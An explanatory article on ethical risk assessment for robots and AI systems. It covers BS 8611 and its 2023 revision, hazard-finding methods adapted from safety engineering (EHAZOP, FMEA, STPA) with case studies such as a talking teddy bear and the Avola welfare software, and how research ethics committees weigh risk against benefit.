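# Ethical risk assessment for robots and AI systems

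## What is an ethical risk assessment?

An ethical risk assessment (ERA) is a structured search for ways a robot or an AI system could damage people's psychological well-being, their society or the environment. The assessors then judge how serious each danger is and choose measures against it. The procedure comes from safety engineering, where engineers review a machine's design before anyone uses it, look for anything that could crush, burn or poison somebody, and change the design accordingly. An ERA follows the same steps but covers more kinds of harm.

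In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) applied the three stages of a typical risk assessment to an imaginary teddy bear that talks using a chatbot and that a small child plays with every day. In the first stage, assessors identify hazards. One hazard they found was deception, since the child may come to believe that the bear has feelings for her. In the second stage, assessors judge the likely impact of the harm and whether it is acceptable. Winfield and Winkle rated this risk as medium. In the third stage, assessors choose measures to address the risk, and here they proposed designing the chatbot so that it never produces sentences such as "I like you" or "why are you sad?". A conventional safety engineer would check for physical hazards, such as the battery overheating or someone tripping over the bear, but not for deception.

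### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday English often treats as synonyms. Their definitions for machinery come from ISO 12100, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) presents them alongside dictionary definitions. Harm is "physical injury or damage to health". A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A saw blade is therefore a hazard even in an empty workshop, but the risk depends on who can reach it, how often, and how badly it could injure a hand.

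ISO calls the step between hazard and harm a hazardous situation. *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft revision of ISO's machinery standard, defines it as a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. For the bear, the hazard is its affectionate talk, the hazardous situation is the child's hours alone with the bear, and the harm might be her distress when it breaks. A designer can intervene at more than one step, for example by changing how the bear talks or limiting those hours.

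ISO 12100 covers only harm to people. It excludes domestic animals, property and the environment, although the revision's drafters remark that the same process can work equally well for those. The standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, already goes further. Its third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment, and property includes data. Outsourced Pharma (2021) concludes that a leak of patients' records now counts as a harm, whereas the older definition covered only physical injury. Winfield and Winkle cite the 2007 edition, so they started from a narrower engineering definition than the one already in force.

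Sources also differ on what "assessment" covers. In ISO's vocabulary, a risk assessment ends once the assessors have decided whether a risk is acceptable, and the choice of measures belongs to "risk control" or "risk reduction". Winfield and Winkle include that choice in the assessment. Their broader usage at least discourages a team from listing risks without deciding what to do about them.

BS 8611, a guide that the British Standards Institution (BSI) first published in 2016, adapts these definitions to ethical harm. In the 2016 edition, as Winfield and Winkle quote it, ethical harm is anything likely to damage "psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is any potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

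The BS 8611 definition differs slightly from the ISO definition engineers use, which includes the severity of the harm. BS 8611 mentions only the severity of the exposure, so on a literal reading a nearly certain but trivial harm would rank above an unlikely catastrophe. Winfield and Winkle did not apply it literally. They recommended removing one of the bear's functions because of how serious the consequences would be, as well as the risk. It is sensible to follow ISO and treat an ethical risk as the chance that a hazard causes ethical harm, combined with how serious that harm would be.

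Business managers often define risk differently. ISO 31000, a set of guidelines on managing risk in organisations, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk can be an opportunity as well as a threat. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who led the group that revised the medical standard, considers those guidelines unsuitable for product safety. The definition also affects how ethical risks are assessed. Under BS 8611, the damage to a deceived child is the harm, regardless of the effect on the company, whereas a company that measures risk against its own objectives can treat the deception as a threat to its reputation.

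### Where the method came from

Winfield and Winkle describe ethical risk assessment as both old and new. It is old because, in their view, research ethics committees, which vet studies on people, essentially do it already. Winfield (2020), in the blog post *RoboTED*, says it is new because it extends safety engineers' method to ethical risks. The history supports this if a practice about a decade old counts as new.

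In 2010, participants in a workshop run by two British research councils, the EPSRC (for engineering and the physical sciences) and the council for the arts and humanities, drew up five principles of robotics. They thought science fiction and the media had taught people to see robots as an independent species, for good or ill, so they addressed the principles to the people who make and use robots. The second principle, as quoted in Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". The University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots* credits the principles with prompting BSI's working group on robot ethics. The university wrote that account to demonstrate the influence of Winfield's research, but the sequence of events is consistent with its claim. Winfield helped to draft the principles and joined the working group in 2011,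 and the standard was published in April 2016.

BSI had a commercial reason for wanting the guide. Dan Palmer, then its head of manufacturing, argued in BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* that industry needs automation to grow. He said that making automation acceptable requires identifying and addressing hazards such as the dehumanisation of people and over-dependence on robots. BSI's *AMT/10/1*, the public page of the committee in charge of the guide, gives a further reason: robots have moved out of factories and into homes, where they come into close contact with the public. The drafters included engineers, safety experts, ethicists and philosophers.

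By 2020, a published method was already four years old, and one of the two people calling the idea new had helped to write it. Winfield is also the main source for the claim that BS 8611 was the first standard of its kind. In 2016 he said only that it was the first as far as he knew, a remark quoted in Perlongo's *Do no harm, don't discriminate*. Three years later, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, Winfield wrote that it was "almost certainly" the first.

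### What BS 8611 contains

BSI sells the standard, and in 2017 a copy cost non-members £158. Outsiders know its contents mostly from published descriptions, the fullest of which cover the 2016 edition. According to Winfield, that edition centres on 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes loss of trust, deception, infringements of privacy and confidentiality, addiction and loss of employment. Winfield and Winkle add anthropomorphisation, the tendency to credit a machine with human qualities, as can happen with the talking bear.

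*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article for machine builders, goes through the 2016 edition clause by clause. A four-page table with five columns lists the hazards. One row is paraphrased below.

| Ethical hazard | Ethical risk | Mitigation | Comment | Verification or validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot "trusts" a human whom it should not | Malicious or inadequate human control | A model of what proper human control looks like | The robot should be able to reach a safe state, whatever other tasks it has in hand | Software verification; expert guidance |

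For a delivery robot that takes orders from any passer-by, the row in the BS 8611 table gives the designer a danger to consider, a kind of remedy and a way to check that the remedy works. The table has no column for the level of risk, so the designer has to rate the risk from the facts of the case, using qualitative judgement, numbers or both. Winfield and Winkle's own tables include that column.

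The table belongs to Clause 4, which also covers how to look for hazards, including those to animals. The clause offers a general benchmark that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator who performs the same action. This works fairly well for a robot that takes over a job, but less well for a toy bear that tells stories, remembers faces and relays a child's words to her parents, since no human operator does all of that. The clause also covers robots that learn. Two identical machines may learn different things and so pose different risks, and the drafters want designers and operators to be able to recognise the changes in each machine.

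The remaining clauses follow the order of a design project. Clause 5 sets out ethical guidelines, drawn partly from the EPSRC principles, and lists 16 examples of organisations that can help developers consult the public. Clause 6 adapts the approach used in machinery safety. It says designers should make the robot "inherently ethical" where they can and add safeguards where they cannot, until the ethical risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Clause 7 covers how to check the result, and acknowledges that a precise ethical specification may be hard to obtain and that validation results may differ between users. Clause 8 covers manuals, markings and warnings, and notes that some users will be unable to read or hear them.

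According to its foreword, the guide's 2016 edition does not deal with "non-embodied autonomous systems", meaning software without a robot's body. This gap matters for AI because a child could grow as fond of a chatbot on a phone as of the same chatbot inside a toy bear, but the guide covers only the one in the bear.

### Its status, and the 2023 revision

BS 8611 is guidance, and its foreword says that it should not be quoted as a specification or a code of practice and that no one can claim compliance with it. A toymaker can therefore use the guide but cannot advertise that a toy meets it, and an inspector cannot certify a toy against it. Some accounts of the standard have overlooked this. IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe* reported the advice that robots "cannot be capable of deception", which sounds like a ban.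 Winfield himself wrote in 2018 that compliance with standards such as BS 8611 would support manufacturers in behaving ethically. The writer for machine builders was more accurate in calling the document groundbreaking but, in places, more like a draft than a finished standard.

BSI proposed a revision in 2021. New types of robot with their own ethical hazards had appeared since 2016, and the committee had been collecting information about them. The project page, BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, warns that the guide's mitigations may not be sufficient for every situation. BSI released a draft for comment, *BS 8611. Robots and robotic devices* (2022), in October 2022, then published the new edition and withdrew the old one on 27 March 2023.

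*BS 8611:2023* (BSI, 2023) mainly revises Table 1, the ethical guidelines in Clause 5, and the checks in Clause 7, with the stated aim of helping users identify ethical risks better. The other changes are editorial corrections and renumbering. BSI describes the new edition as covering the robot's whole life cycle and lists managers and operators, as well as designers, among its intended readers. Because Table 1 was revised, the figure of 20 hazards and the row shown above are safe to cite only for the 2016 edition.

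### A rival definition

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) disagree that harm is the right place to begin. In *Ethical risk for AI*, they define ethical risk as the possibility that one stakeholder in an AI system will fail in an ethical responsibility towards another. Stakeholders are the people who can affect the system or be affected by its use, from developers and regulators to bystanders.

Douglas and colleagues object that the BS 8611 definition leans towards consequentialism, the view that the ethical quality of an act depends on its results. Other moral theories give weight to wrongs, such as disregard for a person's rights, whether or not any damage follows. For example, a driver who races through a town and hits nobody may have done wrong without doing harm. The definition could cover such cases if "harm" were broadened to treat every violated right as an injury to social well-being.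 Douglas and colleagues are wary of this because it hides the difference between harms and wrongs in cases where one occurs without the other.

Douglas and colleagues propose instead to establish who decides about each risk, who benefits from it and who bears it. One of their examples is the robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries passengers. The passenger depends on the developer's decisions but chose to get in, and the developer is accountable to her. A pedestrian on the same street made no such choice and cannot keep the cars away except by campaigning for a ban. They call the developer's relationship to the pedestrian domination, meaning arbitrary power over someone else. In their account, the developer's obligations and the law prevent dependence from becoming domination. An assessor who counted only expected injuries might give the passenger and the pedestrian the same score.

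For the talking bear, the two definitions will usually lead to the same conclusion, but they can differ. Suppose a child believes her bear loves her and grows up perfectly happy. Under BS 8611, there was a hazard but no harm, and good evidence that such children thrive would lower the risk rating. Under the rival definition, a manufacturer who built the bear to give that impression may have failed in a duty of honesty towards her, and evidence that such children are happy does not settle whether it did. Or suppose the manufacturer did everything anyone could ask, and the child grieves when the bear wears out. The possibility of such grief can count as an ethical risk under BS 8611, but under the rival definition it is hard to see whose failure it would be.

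The criticism applies more to the definition in BS 8611 than to the table. The list of hazards includes deception and infringements of privacy, which most people would call wrongs. A team that works through the list will consider them, though it will have to justify acting on them by the damage they might do. The team could also add a column to the table for who decides and who bears the consequences, which would capture much of what Douglas and colleagues want. It would be harder to add BS 8611's approach to theirs, because they offer no scale for ranking one failed responsibility against another. Their stakeholders are also all human, so a landfill full of discarded bears counts only to the extent that somebody owed it to somebody else to prevent it.

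## Which methods for finding hazards come from safety engineering?

BS 8611 gives designers a list of ethical hazards, but the list can only contain those its drafters thought of. To search for others, researchers have borrowed three methods from safety engineering: the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). A HAZOP team looks for departures from what people expect of a system, and an FMEA team looks for parts or steps that fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the way the parts interact causes harm. Much ethical harm arises this way. For example, the talking bear can deceive a child even when its speaker, chatbot and memory all work as designed.

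### HAZOP: departures from what people expect

Engineers developed HAZOP in the 1960s. A team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to each function of a system in turn. For the flow of acid into a tank, "more" would mean that too much acid comes in. The team then works out what could cause that, what would happen as a result and whether the existing safeguards would be enough.

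Catherine Menon and colleagues published an ethical version of HAZOP, called EHAZOP, in 2024. A HAZOP team compares a system's behaviour with its designers' intentions, whereas an EHAZOP team compares it with the user's expectations. The first version had seven guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. The team applies each word to the robot's functions, physical design and level of autonomy, and asks whether ethical harm could follow.

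In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, to which they assigned three functions. Ari reminds the user to take her medication at a set time. It monitors her activity and facial expression, and offers to set up a video call with a relative when it detects that she is lonely. If she has not moved for a while, it suggests stretching exercises and gives feedback as she does them.

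Suppose the team applies "more" to the loneliness function and asks what would happen if the robot did this more than the user expects. She may have thought it would occasionally offer a call, but it monitors her face all day. She has lost privacy, and she never really consented to the monitoring. She may begin to regard her own facial expressions as a problem, which Menon and colleagues class as dehumanisation. If the robot keeps suggesting that she is lonely, she may also come to believe it, even if she did not feel lonely before. The researchers call this "erosion of confidence". *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) lists all four hazards under "more", along with addiction to the robot.

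The workshop had five participants, all of them authors of the method. They recorded 21 applications of ethical hazards. Two of the hazards, erosion of confidence and "lack of associative control", do not appear in BS 8611. The second means that the user may come to associate seeing people with feeling low, because the robot offers company as a remedy for a bad mood. The participants ran out of time before applying every guide word to every function, so their list is incomplete. They also knew the method well and had reason to want it to work.

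A later trial used outside participants, thirteen students aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school in Hatfield. They spent half a day on the same three functions with Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot. By then the researchers had added an eighth guide word, "different". The students noticed sooner than the adults had that a robot urging people to exercise or socialise does not allow for cultures that value stillness and silence. The results of the two workshops include a third hazard missing from BS 8611, "cultural flattening", in which the user takes the robot's prompts as a guide to how she ought to live and loses touch with her own culture. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this is related to a hazard the standard does list, lack of respect for cultural diversity, so how new it is depends on how narrowly each hazard is defined.

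Afterwards, 75% of the students who answered a question about this thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. This is weak evidence that the guide words help, because at most 13 people answered and no comparison group discussed the robot without them. Participants in both workshops thought the most helpful results came from the discussion that followed the guide words, and Menon and Rainer suggest that the facilitator should mostly take notes by that stage. Neither workshop recruited the frail or elderly people most likely to live with such a robot. To make the method easier for non-engineers, the researchers propose describing robots through short stories, and have tested a way of improving the stories with writers in Belfast. They have not yet run the whole process from story to hazard list.

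*Stories and Computing*, a website about EHAZOP, recommends the method only for machines that deal with the public, but allows its use on AI without a body, which the 2016 edition of BS 8611 left out. The method's main weakness is that its guide words describe gaps between expectation and behaviour, so they give little help with a machine that behaves exactly as its user expects. For example, if a child expects her bear to love her and it talks as if it does, nothing about its behaviour is late, missing or excessive. The Ari and Pepper workshops did record deception, but in cases such as a user who wrongly believes that the robot is watching over her.

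### FMEA: parts and steps that fail

An FMEA begins with a list of a system's functions, or of the steps in a process. For each one, the team lists the "failure modes", meaning the ways it could go wrong, and records each failure's effect, its cause and how someone would detect it. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, which helps it decide what to fix first. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) classifies FMEA as forward chaining, because the reasoning runs from a failed component to its consequences rather than from a disaster back to its causes.

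Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA to software that generates images from written descriptions. Before training such a system, developers filter the captions and pictures, and one step removes text that is not in English. This filter can fail by letting foreign text through, or by discarding English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. If it discards those words, the system may be unable to draw what they describe. New words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups may find the software useless for their work. The cause is a filter that does not recognise recent English, and somebody could detect the problem by reading a sample of the discarded text.

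Rismani and colleagues found 22 failure modes in the data-preparation stage alone, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. They followed the standard FMEA procedure, without adapting it to look for such implications. FMEA can therefore find ethical hazards that result from a failure. It is less useful when the designers' intention is the problem. For example, if a toymaker wants a bear that seems to love its owner, an FMEA of the function "express affection" would treat sounding cold as a failure, but not the simulated affection itself.

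Some researchers have widened the idea of failure to deal with this. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) introduces "sociotechnical failure modes", which are ways in which a system, its creators or users, or the social structures around it bring risk or harm to somebody. The bear's deception would qualify, but a team working through a list of the bear's functions would still have no step at which to find it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) stays closer to engineering. Its "AI-FMEA" covers failures in data, models, tools and organisations, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Those failures can cause ethical harm, but the analysis aims to improve reliability, and a bear that works reliably could still deceive people.

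### STPA: harm without a broken part

STPA, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control over a whole system, including its people and organisations. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to study Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city consult when deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies the written rules to an applicant's records and makes a recommendation, and the caseworker makes the final decision.

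The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as the wrongful denial of benefits.
2. They map the control structure, showing who or what directs whom and what information comes back. The Avola map extends from the software and the caseworker up to the city council and the national parliament, and includes the complaints procedure, the municipal ombudsman and the courts.
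3. They take each decision or instruction on the map and consider how it could be unsafe. Somebody might fail to give it, give it when they should not, give it too early or too late, or keep it up for too long.
4. They construct scenarios that explain how an unsafe action could come about and lead to a loss.

In one scenario, a citizen has not updated her details, and Avola recommends refusal based on an old record. The caseworker assumes that software that merely implements the law must be right. She may also be short of time, and if she disagrees with Avola, she may have to justify herself to quality-control staff. She approves the refusal, and the citizen loses money she is entitled to. The program has applied its rules as its designers intended, so an FMEA of the program might find nothing wrong.

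The citizen can complain, but her own caseworker handles the complaint. If nobody compares complaints across cases, a pattern of errors can go unnoticed, leaving the developer unaware that the software needs changing. An internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights gave no error rate, because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The table below simplifies three entries from the analysis.

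| Loss | What makes it possible | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen is denied benefits | Caseworkers rely too heavily on Avola | A caseworker approves a mistaken recommendation |
| The system's performance deteriorates | Nobody learns from complaints taken together | Nobody requests a change to the software |
| A citizen cannot contest a decision | The city's public register of algorithms has no clear audience | The citizen cannot challenge Avola through the complaints procedure |

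Being unable to contest a decision is a loss even if the decision was correct. STPA can therefore cover a wrong that causes no further damage, which answers part of Douglas and colleagues' objection to BS 8611.

STPA takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that it needs experts and that engineers mainly use it in fields such as aviation, where accidents can kill people. It can also leave out what matters most to the people affected. For example, a map of the system can show that a citizen has three ways to appeal without showing that she is too frightened or exhausted to use any of them. Two of the eight participants in the Avola study worked for the municipal ombudsman, and they contributed least to the map. One pointed out that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. The other said that ombudsmen start from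 the human interest and called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking".

### Do they suit machine learning?

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), the lead author asked 30 practitioners at six companies whether FMEA and STPA could help them manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The practitioners were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. They described their existing practices as improvised and inconsistent. Some defined an ethical risk as a harm to users or society, others as a breach of company principles or a violation of human rights. The interviewer then explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it with them for about ten.

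The practitioners agreed that both methods would give their work a sound structure. Many liked the fact that STPA starts with stakeholders, their values and what they could lose. They also raised serious objections:

- FMEA has no step for studying the social setting in which people will use the system.
- A large model is hard to divide into functions, because its abilities have no clear boundaries inside it.
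- Both methods assume a known use, and a general-purpose language model has thousands.
- The arrows on an STPA diagram are crude substitutes for social relationships, and it is unclear how to draw them for ecological harm.
- FMEA does not settle whether the analyst should put the company, its users or society first when describing an effect.

The most common first reaction was about the companies. They reward product teams for launching products, and anyone who finds a reason to delay is unwelcome. One product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

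These were first impressions from people who had no expertise in safety engineering and mostly worked for large multinationals, so they are better evidence of whether companies would adopt the methods than of whether the methods work. The 2023 study of image generators comes closer to testing the methods themselves. The researchers held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such systems. They then did an FMEA and an STPA on each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with content filters, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The researchers found more than 50 failures and hazards in total.

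FMEA and STPA both uncovered the problem with new English words. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the ethics staff might tell the product team too late which material to filter out, or the product team might never see how the filters perform. An FMEA that follows the data from one processing step to the next can easily miss these problems because no processing step has failed.

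The six analyses show that a careful team can find social hazards with unmodified engineering methods, but there was no comparison group to test whether the methods find more than an ordinary discussion would. One person led all six, so ideas from one could have carried over into another. Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research, and acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened yet. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that STPA was also easy to apply to AI systems in three further case studies. The resulting guideline was piloted with students on a graduate course, so it is unclear how well it would work in a company facing a launch deadline.

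### Recent uses, and how much ethics they cover

Safety engineers have started to use these methods on robots that work very close to people. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold patients with reduced upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. They worked through the procedure with a variant of HAZOP that uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

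Many of the hazards involved no faulty component. For example, the radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient is still, or the patient might move before the arms have returned to rest. In response, the team added a compulsory pause after any change of posture and a lock on the X-ray until the patient is ready and agrees, the arms are still and the radiographer has confirmed.

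Almost all of this concerns physical safety. The study rates hazards as high, medium or low, with a separate level called "Annoyance" for non-physical effects such as delay, frustration and mild anxiety. The scale has no suitable level for the humiliation a patient may feel while a machine holds her in place. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that non-physical harm can extend to deep distress and violations of dignity, and they intend to add more levels. They had already protected privacy by tracking patients with thermal sensors instead of ordinary cameras.

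Work on self-driving cars goes further into psychological harm. A manoeuvre can be physically safe and still terrify a passenger who does not understand it. In *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) conclude that conventional safety methods are inadequate for this, and adapt STPA to cover psychological losses. They propose to judge severity by measuring the passenger's trust, sense of control, sense of support and ability to predict the car, using questionnaires and signs such as heart rate. A companion paper, *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds a preparatory step in which analysts identify the stakeholders and what is psychologically at stake. The research aims partly to make the public more willing to accept these cars. That differs from preventing ethical harm, because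 a passenger who trusts a car more than its abilities justify may feel calm when she should be worried.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes an automated safety check for robots that take commands in ordinary language. Before the robot acts, a language model checks the task, the surroundings and the user's characteristics for hazards under four headings. The psychological heading includes fear, intimidation, invasion of privacy and violation of dignity, so the check covers many ethical harms. But it examines each command separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over many requests, such as when a lonely man asks his robot for company every evening for a year.

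### Where the analogy with physical safety breaks down

Safety analysis depends on people agreeing that something is a loss and being able to trace it to a specific event. Everyone agrees that a crushed hand is a loss, for example, and an investigator can usually trace it to a particular machine on a particular day. With ethical harms, people often disagree about whether there was a loss or can't trace it to a specific event.

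People may disagree about whether harm has occurred. In the analysis of the filmmaker's work, one failure mode was choosing an image that could hurt the audience. But Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that some art is meant to provoke, so whether this is a failure depends on what the artist intended. Unlike physical injury, ethical harm can also depend on perception. Menon and Rainer point out that a person who believes a system is biased against her may suffer ethical harm even if it isn't.

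Other ethical harms are spread across too many people, or build up too slowly, to trace. When a filter removes one slang word, no individual artist can show that she has lost anything. An EHAZOP team looks for differences between what a user expects and what the robot does, but a slow harm can remove those differences. After a year of prompts from a robot, for example, its user expects them.

Defenders of STPA argue that analysts can begin without everyone agreeing that an outcome is bad, because Leveson's approach defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable. As Sirgabsou and colleagues note, those losses need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA in building a case that an AI system meets ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness as an example. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* includes discriminatory service and political polarisation.

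This reply is good in principle, and better than HAZOP or FMEA allows, but in practice the analysts tend to choose the losses themselves. De Troya and colleagues asked participants to help with the map but completed the rest of the analysis on their own, and no benefit claimants took part. In the study of image generators, the researchers derived six losses from what artists and developers said they valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The list omits two worries that the same paper reports among artists, which are losing their livelihoods and having developers train models on their work. The analysis of the training data also began only after somebody had collected it.

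STPA also doesn't resolve conflicts between losses. A stricter image filter blocks more harmful pictures but stops more artists from making legitimate ones. The analysis shows that the filter's threshold affects both losses, but someone still has to decide how much of each to tolerate.

STPA does somewhat better with slow and diffuse harms. It cannot trace them to a cause, but it can show that nobody is in a position to notice them. The Avola study found that the city kept no count of errors and might have no way to spot a pattern in complaints. The city could correct both problems without first establishing how many people had wrongly lost benefits, which the study did not determine.

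None of these methods is designed to establish whether a system should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender from their appearance. FMEA or STPA might make it slightly safer, but could not answer "is this a good technology for society?" An STPA team could list being classified by a machine as a loss in itself, but the only sure way to prevent that loss would be to abandon the product, and a team that the manufacturer pays to improve the product is unlikely to recommend that.

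## What comes from research ethics committees, and what do those committees leave out?

The methods engineers use to find hazards produce a list, usually written by people who work for whoever is building the product. Research ethics committees add a decision by people who are not running the project. Winfield and Winkle remark that these committees already do ethical risk assessment, but the only source they cite, *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* by Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012), supports this less than the citation suggests. Bernabe and colleagues thought that committees lacked a sound method for weighing risks, and that finding the risks was not a committee's job.

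### How a committee works

American research ethics committees, called institutional review boards, follow federal regulations known as the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services provides the text in *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Suppose a university has a federal grant to study how forty children play with the talking bear. A board must approve the study before any child meets the bear. The board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no other tie to the university, even through family. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not otherwise take part in the review.

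The board must confirm that the researchers have reduced the risks to the children as far as a sound study allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit to the children and the importance of the knowledge the researchers hope to gain. It must also confirm that the choice of children is fair and that the researchers will protect the children's privacy. Because children are vulnerable to pressure, the study needs extra safeguards, and a board that often reviews such studies should consider appointing a member who has experience with children.

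The researchers must then get consent from someone with the legal authority to decide for the child. They must first explain the facts most likely to affect the decision, in language that person can understand. They must also describe the foreseeable risks and make clear that the child can leave the study at any time without penalty. They may not ask the family to give up any legal rights.

The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researchers respond. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has refused. After a study begins, the board reviews it at least once a year if it is one of the riskier ones, and can suspend any study that causes unexpected serious harm. Researchers must go back to the board before changing an approved study, unless the change is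 needed to remove an immediate danger.

Like an ethical risk assessment, review by a research ethics committee considers psychological harm and privacy, and favours reducing a risk before accepting it. But the committee can also refuse to approve a study. Winfield and Winkle advise design teams to consult psychologists and representative users, but their procedure gives nobody outside the team the authority to stop a product.

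### How committees weigh risk against benefit

The Common Rule requires risks to be "reasonable" but gives boards no procedure for judging whether they are. Bernabe and colleagues examined the two leading procedures, both of which come from medical research.

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's Component Analysis divides a study into its separate procedures. A procedure that might help the participant, such as a new treatment, can justify more risk than one that only produces knowledge, such as an extra scan. The first kind is acceptable only if experts honestly disagree about which treatment is best and the treatment is consistent with competent care. For the second kind, the committee compares the risk with the value of the knowledge, and allows vulnerable participants only slightly more risk than they face in everyday life. The benefits of one procedure cannot justify the risks of another.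 If a hospital gave lonely children the bear and also filmed them asleep, the comfort they got from the bear would not justify the filming.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller's Net Risk Test drops the distinction between the two types of procedure. The committee first minimises the risk of everything the researchers plan to do. It then considers whether the possible benefit of each intervention to the participant makes up for its risk. Any risk left over is the "net risk", which must be low and justified by the social value of the intervention. Finally, the committee adds up the net risks to check that the total is not excessive.

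Bernabe and colleagues object that both procedures run together four tasks that risk specialists carry out in order:

1. Analysis, which means finding out what could happen, good or bad, and why.
2. Evaluation, which compares those possibilities with explicit criteria.
3. Treatment, which means choosing measures to lower the risks or increase the benefits.
4. The decision whether the study may go ahead.

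Under the Net Risk Test, for example, the committee reduces risks before anyone has systematically listed them. A committee has only a few hours to do all four tasks, so its members rely on intuition to decide what to discuss and what to accept. Bernabe and colleagues call this practice "vague, general, and plainly intuitive", a phrase they take from an earlier critic of similar decision-making.

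Bernabe and colleagues suggest that committee members score each option on each factor and give each factor a weight. In their invented comparison of two psychiatric drugs, the new drug scores 90 on suicidal ideation and the standard drug scores 40. The factor has a weight of 0.9, so it adds 81 points to the new drug's total and 36 to the standard drug's. How a patient takes the drug, a matter of convenience, has a weight of only 0.4. Other ethicists had objected that such a formula gives only one verdict on any study. Bernabe and colleagues reply that the numbers are meant to show where members disagree. If one member gives suicidal ideation a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the committee knows to discuss that factor.

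Bernabe and colleagues would also divide the work differently. The study's sponsor would analyse the risks, because it has the experts and the time. The committee would make its own evaluation, judge the sponsor's proposed measures and take the decision. On this account, a committee reviews a risk assessment that somebody else has begun, so Winfield and Winkle's remark is only about half right. Leaving the sponsor to list the dangers is safe only if the committee can add to the list. Bernabe and colleagues analysed published procedures and did not observe any committees at work. One of them worked for the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and held its stock, which they disclosed.

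### The same study, different verdicts

If committees rely on intuition, they should often disagree about the same study, and they do. England's Health Research Authority coordinates 67 committees, gives them a common template of ten topics, and sometimes sends one real application to many of them to compare the results. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises and added a third case, in which a research team had submitted its own trial to 12 committees without telling them about the comparison.

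| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 0.23 |
| A "safer sleep box" for babies who sleep beside their parents | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 0.35 |
| Two blood transfusion practices for premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable (after replies from the researchers) | 0.32 |

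A provisional opinion asks for changes or answers before the committee decides. The consistency score is the share of a committee's concerns that at least half the committees in the exercise also raised. A committee that raised only widely shared concerns would score 1. Only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5.

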